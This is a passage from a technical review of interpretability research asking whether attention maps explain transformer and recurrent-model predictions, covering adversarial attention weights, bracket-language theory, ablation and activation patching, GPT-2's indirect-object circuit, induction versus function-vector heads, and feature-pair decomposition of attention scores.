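where $a$ is the adversary, $b$ is the original model, and TVD is the total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no question is the difference between the two predicted probabilities. A larger $\lambda$ rewards more distant weights. Unlike a search on each text, this has to produce its alternative weights with one set of parameters. The table gives F1 scores for two levels of divergence, alongside those for learned and uniform weights.

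| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Adversary, JSD about 0.4–0.5 | Adversary, greatest JSD (0.65–0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.775 | 0.643 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.942 | 0.872 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.906 | 0.885 |

So models can have substantially different attention and predict equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that searching separately on each text had exaggerated how easily weights can be changed without hurting predictions, but they confirmed that such changes are possible. How far the weights can change depends on the task. On IMDb, the adversarial model could use almost completely different weights and still do slightly better than a model with uniform attention. On diabetes, the same degree of divergence lowered the score by 0.13.

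In the remaining test, the researchers checked whether the weights are useful to another model. They replaced the BiLSTM with a small network that processes each word on its own, and made it combine the words using weights supplied from outside the network, during both training and testing.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
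| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the four tasks. The exception was anaemia, which the researchers attributed to its many positive cases and to notes in which a few words reveal the answer.

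Attention weights can be useful to a second model without being faithful to the first. The BiLSTM read the whole text before it computed its weights, so they may carry context that the small network can't see, and a weight can mark a relevant word even if the original prediction didn't depend on it. In the IMDb column, the adversary scored 0.905 at the setting used here, as good as the original model, yet the small network scored below the uniform baseline when it used the adversary's weights. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether its heatmap will be useful to the small network.

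Researchers have since looked for conditions under which attention is more trustworthy. In *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ranked hidden states by attention weight and measured how much information the states at each rank carry about the model's output. With a BiLSTM and the additive attention used in the 2019 papers, higher-ranked states tended to carry more information, but the order was unreliable when the weights were close together. Because they pooled states of the same rank across many texts, their results support a general tendency but not the interpretation of any single heatmap.

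The argument over whether an explanation must be unique still shapes applied work. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends attention over the sentences of a legal case as one possible explanation among others, and checks it by removing the most-attended sentences. This check is sensible if it also measures the effect of removing other sentences, because removing any sentence may change a prediction.

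### Can transformers behave alike with different maps?

The adversary was trained to produce different attention maps. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked whether transformers learn different maps without being trained to do so. They studied models that predict the next symbol in a string of nested brackets, a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Such strings form a Dyck language. With two types of bracket, "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not.

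The textbook method for matching brackets adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears. The top of the stack is therefore always the bracket that has to close next. If a head implemented this method directly, its attention map would have a bright cell at the last unmatched opening bracket. Earlier researchers had seen such stack-like maps in trained models, but these maps aren't necessarily a sign that a model has learned the task.

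Wen and colleagues analysed a two-layer transformer whose first layer records only the type of each bracket and its depth, meaning how many brackets are open at that point. They derived what the second layer's attention must satisfy if the model is to predict perfectly on strings of any length. Let $o$ and $c$ be the first-layer vectors of an opening bracket and its partner, and let $q$ and $q'$ be those of any two closing brackets that leave something open. In the notation used for attention heads earlier, the balance condition is

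$$(q - q')\, W_Q W_K^{\top} (o - c)^{\top} = 0$$

The gap between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same whichever closing bracket is attending to them. A fixed gap in scores means a fixed ratio of weights. If the opening bracket always scores 1 higher, it always gets 2.72 times as much weight as its partner. The partner's value vector can then be 2.72 times as long and point the opposite way, so that the pair adds nothing to the weighted sum. Only the unmatched brackets contribute to the sum, and these are the ones that matter for the next symbol.

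The proof that the condition is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a standard argument about formal languages that repeats part of a string. Take a string that still has an open bracket, and insert the same matched pair $\beta$ times. The correct prediction doesn't change. If the original string contributes a vector $v$ to the attention output and each inserted pair adds $u$, then after normalisation the output is

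$$\frac{v + \beta u}{\|v + \beta u\|} \;\to\; \frac{u}{\|u\|} \quad \text{as } \beta \to \infty, \text{ if } u \neq 0$$

The limit does not depend on $v$, so the model can no longer determine which type of bracket must be closed next. Perfect prediction at every length therefore requires $u = 0$. Wen and colleagues prove an approximate version for models that are nearly perfect on strings of limited length, in which the permitted imbalance shrinks as the strings get longer.

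The condition places almost no constraint on the attention map. Uniform attention satisfies it, since every score gap is zero. In the first layer, a uniform average lets the model compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a start token indicates the string's length. Together, these give the depth. In the second layer, matched brackets have equal and opposite value vectors, so each pair cancels. The feed-forward block then identifies the innermost bracket still open. When the researchers trained models with attention fixed at uniform, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent. These models' attention maps would be the same for any string of a given length, whatever the task.

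### What training produced

Wen and colleagues tested whether training finds the odd solutions that the proof shows exist. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their second-layer maps were not stack-like. The researchers measured how much the maps differed between models by adding up the squared differences between corresponding cells and averaging this over models trained from 40 random starting points.

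| Models compared, on one string of 16 brackets | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Standard training, with position information | 2.20 |
| Standard training, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random maps | 2.85 |

Two separately trained models thus differ in their maps nearly as much as two random maps do. Trained maps can differ even more than random ones, because random rows tend to be spread out, while two rows that each put all their weight on a different position differ by 2. In a further set of runs with a slightly different architecture, random maps varied by 3.33, second-layer maps by 5.1 to 9.3, and the third-layer maps of deeper models by 23.6 to 25.7. First-layer maps hardly varied, at 0.05 to 0.23, and in the three-layer models they were close to uniform.

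When the researchers restricted the first layer to fix what the second layer receives, the second layer's attention maps varied about 90 per cent less. They suggest that the restriction steers training towards a narrower range of solutions. Much of the variation in second-layer maps seems to come from the first layer's output, which those maps don't show. Even among the restricted models, changing the learning rate or how the first layer encoded type and depth produced different maps, most of them not stack-like.

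Readable maps can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy its input, which it did with over 96 per cent accuracy. Its maps had tidy patterns, such as one layer's attention to closing brackets. These patterns are unrelated to copying, which a model can do by carrying each token forward in the residual stream.

The balance condition was more informative than the appearance of the maps. On complete strings about 16 times as long as those in training, models that violated the condition less did better, and training that discouraged violations improved performance. On unfinished strings, the size of the violation did not predict performance, though discouraging violations during training still helped. Checking the condition requires the value vectors and the scores, so it can't be done from a heatmap.

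### How far the bracket result carries

The theorem applies to a slightly unusual transformer, which normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. Wen and colleagues say that similar conditions remain necessary in a standard GPT layer, but that balance no longer guarantees perfect prediction at every length, because the attention output shrinks as the string gets longer. In practice, standard models learned the short strings just as well, and their attention maps varied as much.

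Larger models can copy any of these solutions by leaving their extra layers idle, so the set of possible attention maps only grows with size. Experiments are needed to determine whether training on ordinary text produces such varied maps. Predicting text requires many skills, and a head that supports several of them may have less room to vary than one that only balances brackets.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, tested how similar the attention heads of GPT-style language models are when the same model is trained again. They trained 26 configurations, 50 times each for the smaller ones and 5 times each for those the size of GPT-2 small. They paired each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another trained copy, using the cosine similarity of their attention maps over 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity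 was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again towards the output. It also fell as prompts lengthened from 5 to 50 tokens.

Language models are therefore much more consistent than the bracket models in their early layers, but clearly less so in the middle. A similarity of 0.70 can also overstate how alike two heads are. If two heads each put 0.7 of their weight on the first token and 0.3 on different other tokens, their cosine similarity for that row is 0.84, although their weights overlap only on the sink. Choosing the best match raises the similarity further. Bali and colleagues also report that unstable heads in deeper layers tend to matter more than others in the same layer, so a study that kept only reproducible heads could miss important ones. Changing the form of weight decay, which keeps parameters small, made heads considerably more stable.

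*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) followed previous-token heads in several Pythia language models, each trained from different random starting points. These heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but in different places. The claim that this model family develops previous-token heads therefore held up across retraining, whereas a claim about a particular head number applies to one set of trained parameters.

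### Evidence from transformers on the original question

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) addresses the 2019 question directly in a small transformer trained on a number theory problem, in which an integer labels each input position. Positions 11 and 13 received the most attention. Activation patching ranked position 31 first, although that position received less than 0.01 of the attention in the head reported for comparison. Patching ranked position 13 second and left position 11 out of the top ten. The attention maps correctly suggested that prime-numbered positions matter, but not which ones matter most, and they missed three non-prime positions in the patching top ten.

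*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) describes a test that increased attention instead of rearranging it. In every head and layer, the researchers added a constant to the pre-softmax attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark. With the largest constant, these tokens received 16 to 24 per cent more attention at a distance of five tokens. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The effects in OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed early signs of harm.

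The researchers conclude that such tokens contribute through the contents of their hidden states, not through the attention they receive. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that adding attention to these tokens indiscriminately across all heads doesn't help. It can't show whether the models needed the attention those tokens were already getting, because testing that would require taking it away. The researchers also checked the shift in attention only at short range, while their null results extend to distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The Llama tests used only two random seeds.

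### Which claims survive

The tests bear on different claims, so "attention is explanation" has no single verdict.

| Claim based on an attention map | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model would have answered differently if it had attended elsewhere | Shuffled and adversarial weights | Often false for recurrent classifiers; usually true where a few words decide the answer |
| The weights rank the inputs by importance | Kendall's tau and ranked erasure | Unreliable when an encoder mixes the words first; much better without one |
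| The top-weighted state matters more than a random one | Single erasure | Usually true, though the effect is often too small to change the decision |
| Learned weights are arbitrary | Imposing them on a simpler model | False on the four tasks tested |
| A model that has mastered a task will have the map its textbook algorithm suggests | Bracket languages | False |
| The same kind of head will appear if the model is trained again | Retrained language models | True for previous-token heads; weaker for middle-layer heads in general |

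The first and third rows are compatible, because a state can matter more than its neighbours and still be dispensable if other states carry the same evidence. This is common in text, and it explains how the same experiments could provide evidence for both sides of the debate.

None of these results rules out explaining what a particular head does in a particular model. Wen and colleagues say this about their own theorem, which concerns methods that inspect one component at a time. Researchers can base an explanation on the value vectors, the other layers and the effect on the output as well as the attention map, then test it by removing or replacing the relevant parts of the model.

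## Checking a map by intervening on the model

The 2019 experiments rearranged or erased attention in small classifiers with one or two attention layers. A transformer can have hundreds of heads, so a researcher who sees a bright cell in one head's map has to find out whether that head affects the answer. An intervention can settle this if the claim is specific enough for a result to contradict it.

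### From a bright cell to predictions

GPT-2 small normally completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Suppose one head's attention map has a bright cell in the row for the final "to" and the column for "Mary", and a researcher claims that the head carries the name to the last position. Several predictions follow from this claim.

| Prediction | Test |
|---|---|
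| The model needs this head's output to prefer "Mary" | Ablate the head |
| What matters is what the head takes from "Mary", not from other words | Block its attention from the last position to "Mary" |
| The output depends on which names are in the sentence | Patch in the head's output from a sentence with other names |
| The head matters more than its neighbours | Repeat the tests on random heads from the same layer |

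The researcher also has to choose a measure of the answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied this task, which they call indirect object identification. They used the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" before the final softmax minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Accuracy would be a much less sensitive measure. If an ablation halved the logit difference, the right name would still be about six times as probable, so accuracy might hardly change.

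### Removing the head

Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output with zeros, its average output, or its output on another input (resampling). Suppose a head's output has two entries. The first is always 5, and later layers depend on it to produce any name. The second is 2 for "Mary" and −2 for "John", and the names are equally common.

| Ablation | Replacement output | What the model loses |
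|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | Which name it is, and that a name should follow |
| Mean | (5, 0) | Which name it is |
| Resample | (5, 2) or (5, −2) | Any link between the name and this sentence |

Zero ablation could ruin the answer here even if the head's choice of name made no difference. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output, and they used mean ablation instead.

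A mean ablation removes only what varies among the sentences in the average. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had used the original sentences, the average would have kept the information that one name is repeated, which the model needs for this task. They also averaged over each sentence template separately, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

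### Blocking one link

Ablating a head removes the information it moves from every source position. To test a single cell of the map, a researcher can block attention between that cell's two positions and leave the rest of the head intact.

One way to block attention to a token is to set its score to minus infinity before the softmax, as a causal mask does. The remaining weights then grow so that they still sum to one. In the earlier example with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, blocking the first token would roughly triple the other two, and a change in the answer might be due to that increase. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax avoids the increase, but the weights then sum to only 0.335, which never happens in a standard head. If both methods give the same result, neither side effect is a likely explanation.

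Information can still pass between two positions after the attention link between them is blocked. Another head may carry the same information, or an earlier layer may already have copied it to a third position. Blocking the link in every head and layer stops direct transfer, but information can still travel through other positions.

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) explored blocking as a low-compute way to find which steps in a model's written reasoning affect later ones. They set the attention weights on a step's tokens to zero in one layer, recomputed that layer's attention output and passed the result through little more than a feed-forward block and the output layer. This requires one full run of the model, plus a short calculation for each step. Unless the chosen layer is the last, the method doesn't account for how later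 layers would have processed the change.

### Patching between two runs

Activation patching uses a clean input and a changed one, for example the same sentence with "Mary gave" in place of "John gave", so that the right answer becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on both and copies one internal state from one run into the other. If $F$ is the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", the effect of copying a clean state into the changed run is

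$$\text{share restored} = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{changed}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{changed}}}$$

With values of 3.5 for the clean run, −3.5 for the changed run and −1.4 after patching, the patch restores 30 per cent of the difference.

Patching a clean state into the changed run tests whether that state is enough to bring back the answer, while patching a changed state into the clean run tests whether the clean state is necessary for the answer. If two heads both carry the name and either is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting one doesn't change the answer.

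Wang and colleagues introduced a more selective version called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. For example, the replacement can reach the output layer directly while all later heads still receive the original. This separates the head's direct effect on the answer from its effect through other heads.

The blog post *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow* describes a case where patching found a route that the attention maps did not show. A small model had to look up one bit in a memory, given its address. Flipping the bit at that address changed the output about 99.5 per cent of the time, and flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the model was reading the right cell. With a small memory, the attention maps showed the lookup. With a larger one, the last position barely concentrated its attention on the right cell for most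 addresses. The author then patched clean hidden states into a run with the bit flipped, one layer and position at a time. The positions where this restored the answer traced the bit's path from its memory cell to the output.

### Random heads as a comparison

Removing any head disturbs a model somewhat, so the effect of removing a named head means little unless we compare it with the effect of removing ordinary heads. These should come from the same layer, because a head's effect can depend on its depth.

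*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested the strongest induction head in each of eight small models by ablating it (setting its output to zero) and measuring how well the model still completed a repeated sequence. It compared the damage with that from ablating 24 random heads. All eight models had heads with high induction scores, from 0.87 to 0.98. Ablating the top head had a clear effect in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M and a weaker one in Pythia-410M, but in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not statistically significant. This difference was not visible in the attention maps alone.

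With 24 random heads, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1 in 25, or 0.04, so more comparison heads would make a stronger test. The study also ablated the feed-forward block in the same layer, which lowered the score at least as much as ablating the head did. In Pythia-70M, the score fell by 2.16 without the feed-forward block and by 1.41 without the head.

### The indirect-object task, head by head

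Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution at the last position with the one it made on a sentence containing three unrelated names. Only a few heads in the final layers had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) caused the largest drops in the logit difference.

These heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59, so in this case the bright cell is consistent with the intervention. The researchers also tested whether the heads copy what they attend to. They passed names through each head's value and output matrices, as if the head attended only to that name. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. They called these three heads name movers.

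Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the names, but patching them increased the logit difference. They lower the score of whichever name they attend to, which may limit the damage from confident mistakes. They look like name movers on an attention map, so someone relying on the map alone would wrongly conclude that they raise that score.

Four heads in layers 7 and 8 steer the name movers away from "John". From the last position, they put about half of their attention on the second "John". But much of the information they pass on is the position of the first "John", which they don't attend to directly. They get that position from heads that are active at the second "John", including two induction heads.

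An induction head would normally raise the probability of the word that followed the first "John". To find out what the two induction heads do in this task, the researchers replaced their outputs, and those of two heads that detect repeated words, with outputs from other sentences. When the other sentence had the first "John" in a different position, the drop in logit difference was at least 88 per cent of the drop from patching the four steering heads. When the name was different but in the same position, it was less than 8 per cent. The two induction heads pass the usual tests on random tokens, but in this task they mainly help to signal a position.

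Under this account, the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, so it should make more errors when the right name is repeated too. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction with passages in which an extra sentence about Mary's day came between the trip to the store and John's gift. GPT-2 ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 per cent of these, compared with 0.7 per cent of ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length wasn't the cause. The researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without studying the heads.

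### Head removal in 2019

Two early studies removed attention heads from translation models to find out how many the models needed. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed one head at a time in an English-to-French model. The part of the model that reads the source sentence had 96 self-attention heads. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality for only 8 of them, and in half of those cases quality improved.

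The other 88 heads weren't necessarily useless, because many heads were dispensable only while most of the others remained. When Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20 per cent of the translation model's heads and 40 per cent of BERT's without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance dropped sharply.

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed heads during training. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate and added a penalty for every open gate. In an English-to-Russian model, removing 38 of the encoder's 48 heads lowered BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points. On film subtitles, keeping 4 heads was enough to stay within 0.25 points of the full model's score.

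They retrained the encoder while the gates closed, so the remaining heads could take over functions of the removed heads. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to follow grammatical relations as well. The result shows that a model can learn to work with ten encoder heads, but not that the other 38 did nothing in the original model.

Voita and colleagues found that positional heads, which attend strongly to adjacent words, were largely the same heads that contributed most to the output. Positional and syntactic heads were also the last to be removed. Kadem and Zheng cite the study as evidence of the opposite, that positional heads were among the least important. For most heads in this model, a sharp attention pattern was a reasonable guide to importance. The only clear exception was a head that attends to rare words, which was very important despite its diffuse attention,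 as Kadem and Zheng say.

### Which heads drive in-context learning

In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Induction heads were long the leading explanation for it. The main alternative is function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, such as "give the antonym".

Researchers identify induction heads from their attention and function-vector heads by patching. They take a prompt whose examples have shuffled answers, replace one head's output with its average over correct prompts for the same task, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises:

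$$S_{\text{FV}} = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head patched}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The function-vector score has an advantage in this comparison because it already selects heads that affect answers to such tasks. To reduce it, they scored heads on 26 tasks and measured how removing those heads affected performance on 19 others.

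Yin and Steinhardt found that mean-ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in larger models. Ablating induction heads still did more harm than ablating random heads. However, a head's function-vector and induction scores are correlated, and in most models the top function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. To account for this overlap, they repeated the test on induction heads outside the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating these heads did about as little harm as ablating random ones. Ablating function-vector heads outside the top 2 per cent for induction still did considerable harm.

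The result depends on how researchers measure in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, though the gap shrank as models got larger. Both kinds of head matter, but for different abilities that researchers call in-context learning.

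Attention patterns also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores, so a head named from an early map might no longer fit that name in the finished model.

Architecture also affects how much a model depends on its induction heads. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three 3-billion-parameter designs: a standard model, one that grew during training by duplicating layers, and one that runs a block of eight layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples most, but the grown and looped models depended more on their induction heads than the standard model did. The looped model's strongest induction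 heads had scores close to the standard model's, so the attention pattern did not show this greater dependence.

In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction heads by mixing repeated random snippets into the training text. In their two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than with ordinary text, but the models did not reliably learn better from examples. The table shows how much scores on 19 simple tasks changed when they removed the top 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer, or the same number of random heads.

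| Parameters | Ordinary text: induction heads removed (%) | Ordinary text: random heads removed (%) | With snippets: induction heads removed (%) | With snippets: random heads removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6 | +17.0 | −4.9 | +7.3 |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6 | −4.2 | −10.3 | +3.8 |
| 1 billion | −19.5 | −4.0 | −14.5 | −2.6 |

Removing induction heads lowered the score more in models trained on ordinary text. Sabry and Belz suggest that training on the snippets produced spare induction heads that could replace one another. One of the random removals raised the score by 17 per cent, so differences of a few points in this table could easily be noise.

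Not all function-vector heads push towards the right answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models examples labelled A or B according to a hidden rule. Some of the heads that responded to the labels supported the correct answer ("writers"), while others suppressed it ("cancellers"). Cancellers gave the example labels 9 to 17 percentage points less attention than writers did, but most cancellers' effects came mainly from the content of the examples and the question. In one head, Wang shuffled the value vectors among the source positions while keeping every attention weight, and therefore the map, fixed. This removed 82 per cent of the head's negative contribution on one task and 52 per cent on the other.

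### Adding attention to function words

Another approach is to increase attention where a map suggests it matters. Dangal and Shakya gave articles, prepositions and punctuation more attention and found no consistent improvement. They added constants of up to 2 to the attention scores, and adding 2 multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 relative to tokens left unchanged. They report that attention to function words rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

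This rise is surprisingly small, because it would require function words to have already held about 80 per cent of the attention. For OPT-1.3B, the reported starting weight of 0.0113 is also the average weight on all tokens at that distance, so the measurement may have included other words. If it did, function words gained more than reported.

In OPT-1.3B, predictions improved by 2.8 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens and worsened by 1.5 points at 40. The test is limited by the small number of Llama runs and by checking the attention shift only at short range. It also applied the same constant to every head and layer, so any benefit in a few heads could have been masked by harmful changes elsewhere.

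Dangal and Shakya also inserted new commas between content words. In GPT-2, this lowered the probability of a word 80 tokens later by 0.007, compared with 0.029 for inserting random content words. They suggest that a new comma helps because it adds a hidden state in which the model can gather context, while extra attention to an existing comma adds nothing new. But the random words went into random positions, so placement may explain part of the difference.

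Lastly, Dangal and Shakya argue that the rate at which attention falls with distance doesn't predict how well a model retrieves facts. With a fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84 per cent of trials, and the 1-billion-parameter Llama did so in 58.5 per cent. They say this is contrary to what one would expect from the attention figures. But attention had fallen by 82 per cent in OPT and 90 per cent in Llama, so the model that kept more of its long-range attention also retrieved better. Two models are too few to settle the question, but this comparison doesn't support their conclusion.

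### States the model never produces

An ablation can do damage simply because it puts the model in a state that no real text would produce. Zeroing is the most obvious case, but a mean can be unnatural too. In the two-entry example, the mean is (5, 0), which no sentence produces. Resampling gives each head a real output, but replacing several heads with outputs from different sentences can still create a combination that never occurs.

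The best protection is to take replacements from closely matched inputs and to try more than one kind of ablation, because an effect that changes sign with the type of ablation can't yet be attributed to the heads being tested. Yin and Steinhardt repeated their main test with zeros and with the outputs of other random heads, and their findings held. In Wang's tests, zeroing the writers reduced accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, but replacing them with their average outputs raised accuracy on one of the two tasks.

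### Heads that take over

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once and expected GPT-2 to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, moved the name instead. The researchers identified eight of these backup heads. In the intact model, four of them behaved much like name movers, while the others followed different patterns, such as attending equally to both names.

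They suspected that dropout had caused this, because it trains a model to work with parts missing. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that one attention layer can compensate for the ablation of another even in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Suppose a head directly adds 2 to the score of the correct next word. If ablating it lowers that score by only 0.5, changes elsewhere in the model have made up the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for individual heads in several models, including Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. For many heads in later layers, such changes made up only part of the loss.

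A small effect from ablation is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing. Path patching to the output gives a better estimate of the head's own contribution, because the later heads' outputs are held fixed. It also helps to repeat the search for important heads after the ablation, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads, and then to ablate both groups together.

### Redundant and opposing heads

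Redundancy can hide a head's role even if no other head changes its behaviour. If either of two heads can supply the name, removing one at a time would make both look unnecessary. Only removing them together would show that the model needs at least one.

Opposing heads cause the reverse problem, because removing them together can hide what each group does. In Pythia-410M, Wang found that zeroing the writers lowered support for the right answer by 0.25 (measured as a difference in log-probability), while zeroing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Zeroing both groups changed it by 0.00, so a researcher who tested only all 14 heads together would have concluded that they didn't matter. Zeroing just the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. Something similar might explain why Katzy et al. could correct some code completions by removing a few heads.

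The remedy is to sort heads by the direction of their effect, then remove them one at a time, in groups and all together. The same tests apply to a proposed circuit, a set of heads that supposedly does the whole task. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit for the indirect-object task kept 87 per cent of the logit difference when every other head was mean-ablated. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model's logit difference, although it left out heads that the model can use.

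They therefore added a test of completeness. If $C$ is the circuit, $M$ the whole model and $F$ the average logit difference, then removing any set of heads $K$ from both should have about the same effect:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The simpler circuit failed when $K$ was a whole class of heads, such as the name movers, because the full model had backups and the circuit did not. The 26-head circuit passed that test and also did well with randomly chosen sets. But 26 heads have 67 million possible subsets, so Wang and colleagues also searched for the largest mismatch by building up $K$ one step at a time. They found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, most of the original 3.56. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers could not explain what the sets had in common.

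## Finding what a head moves and why it attends

When Wang and colleagues patched head 9.9 in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrank, so the head has a causal role. The patch doesn't show which features at the last position and at "Mary" made the head attend from one to the other, or which features it moved from "Mary" to the last position. Another head could have the same attention map and the same effect for different reasons. To find out more, researchers have to split the head's inputs and outputs into parts they can identify.

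### What attribution graphs left out

An attribution graph shows how features influence one another as a model makes a single prediction. In the version Anthropic's researchers used before July 2025, transcoders replaced the feed-forward blocks. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce a block's output using a few active features from a large set. Each node is a feature at one token position, and each edge gives the influence of one feature on a later one.

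The method kept these influences linear by treating the attention weights as constants. According to Kamath and colleagues, the graphs therefore omitted why each head attended where it did and which heads carried each edge. For many prompts, the omitted part was central to the computation. Given a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "B", and the graph had a strong edge from the "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer. The graph did not show why the model had chosen option B rather than A or C.

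### Splitting a score into feature pairs

Kamath and colleagues filled this gap with sparse autoencoders, which approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few features. Each feature $f_m$ has an activation $z_m$, which measures how strongly it is present. The hidden state at position $i$ is then

$$x_i = \sum_m z_m^i f_m + b + e_i$$

where $b$ is a constant bias and $e_i$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. An attention score before the softmax is a product of two hidden states, so multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

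$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n z_m^i\, z_n^j\, p_{mn} + (\text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e), \qquad p_{mn} = \frac{f_m W_Q W_K^{\top} f_n^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar expansion and notes that $p_{mn}$ depends only on the trained weights, while the activations depend on the text. Both methods approximate the normalisation step before the attention block. The researcher sorts the terms by size to see which query-side and key-side features matched.

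One test prompt was the "Aunt Sally" text with the name changed to "Aunt Mary Sue", cut off after the second "Aunt Mary". Haiku completed it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two main matches between the second "Mary" and "Sue". A "Mary" feature matched a feature for the token after "Mary", and a feature for names of aunts and uncles matched itself. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

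| Feature at the second "Mary" (activation) | Feature at "Sue" (activation) | $p_{mn}$ | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" (2) | Token after "Mary" (1.5) | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| Name of aunt or uncle (1) | Name of aunt or uncle (2) | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Name of aunt or uncle (1) | Token after "Mary" (1.5) | −0.20 | −0.3 |
| "Mary" (2) | Name of aunt or uncle (2) | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The contributions add up to a score of 4.0. If there are two other tokens, with scores of 1 and 0, "Sue" gets 94 per cent of the attention. Without the first pair, its score would be 1.0 and its share 42 per cent. The two mixed pairs contribute little, which suggests that the head responds to two separate conditions. Kamath and colleagues saw the same pattern in Haiku. They also found several other matches, including one between the query-side bias and general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names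 whatever the current token is.

A list like this explains a score, but the map shows weights, which also depend on the other tokens' scores. If one of the other two tokens also scored 4.0, "Sue" would get only 50 per cent of the attention, even though its own list would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, but they still have to search by hand for the negative contributions that kept a head from attending elsewhere.

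### Which heads carried an edge

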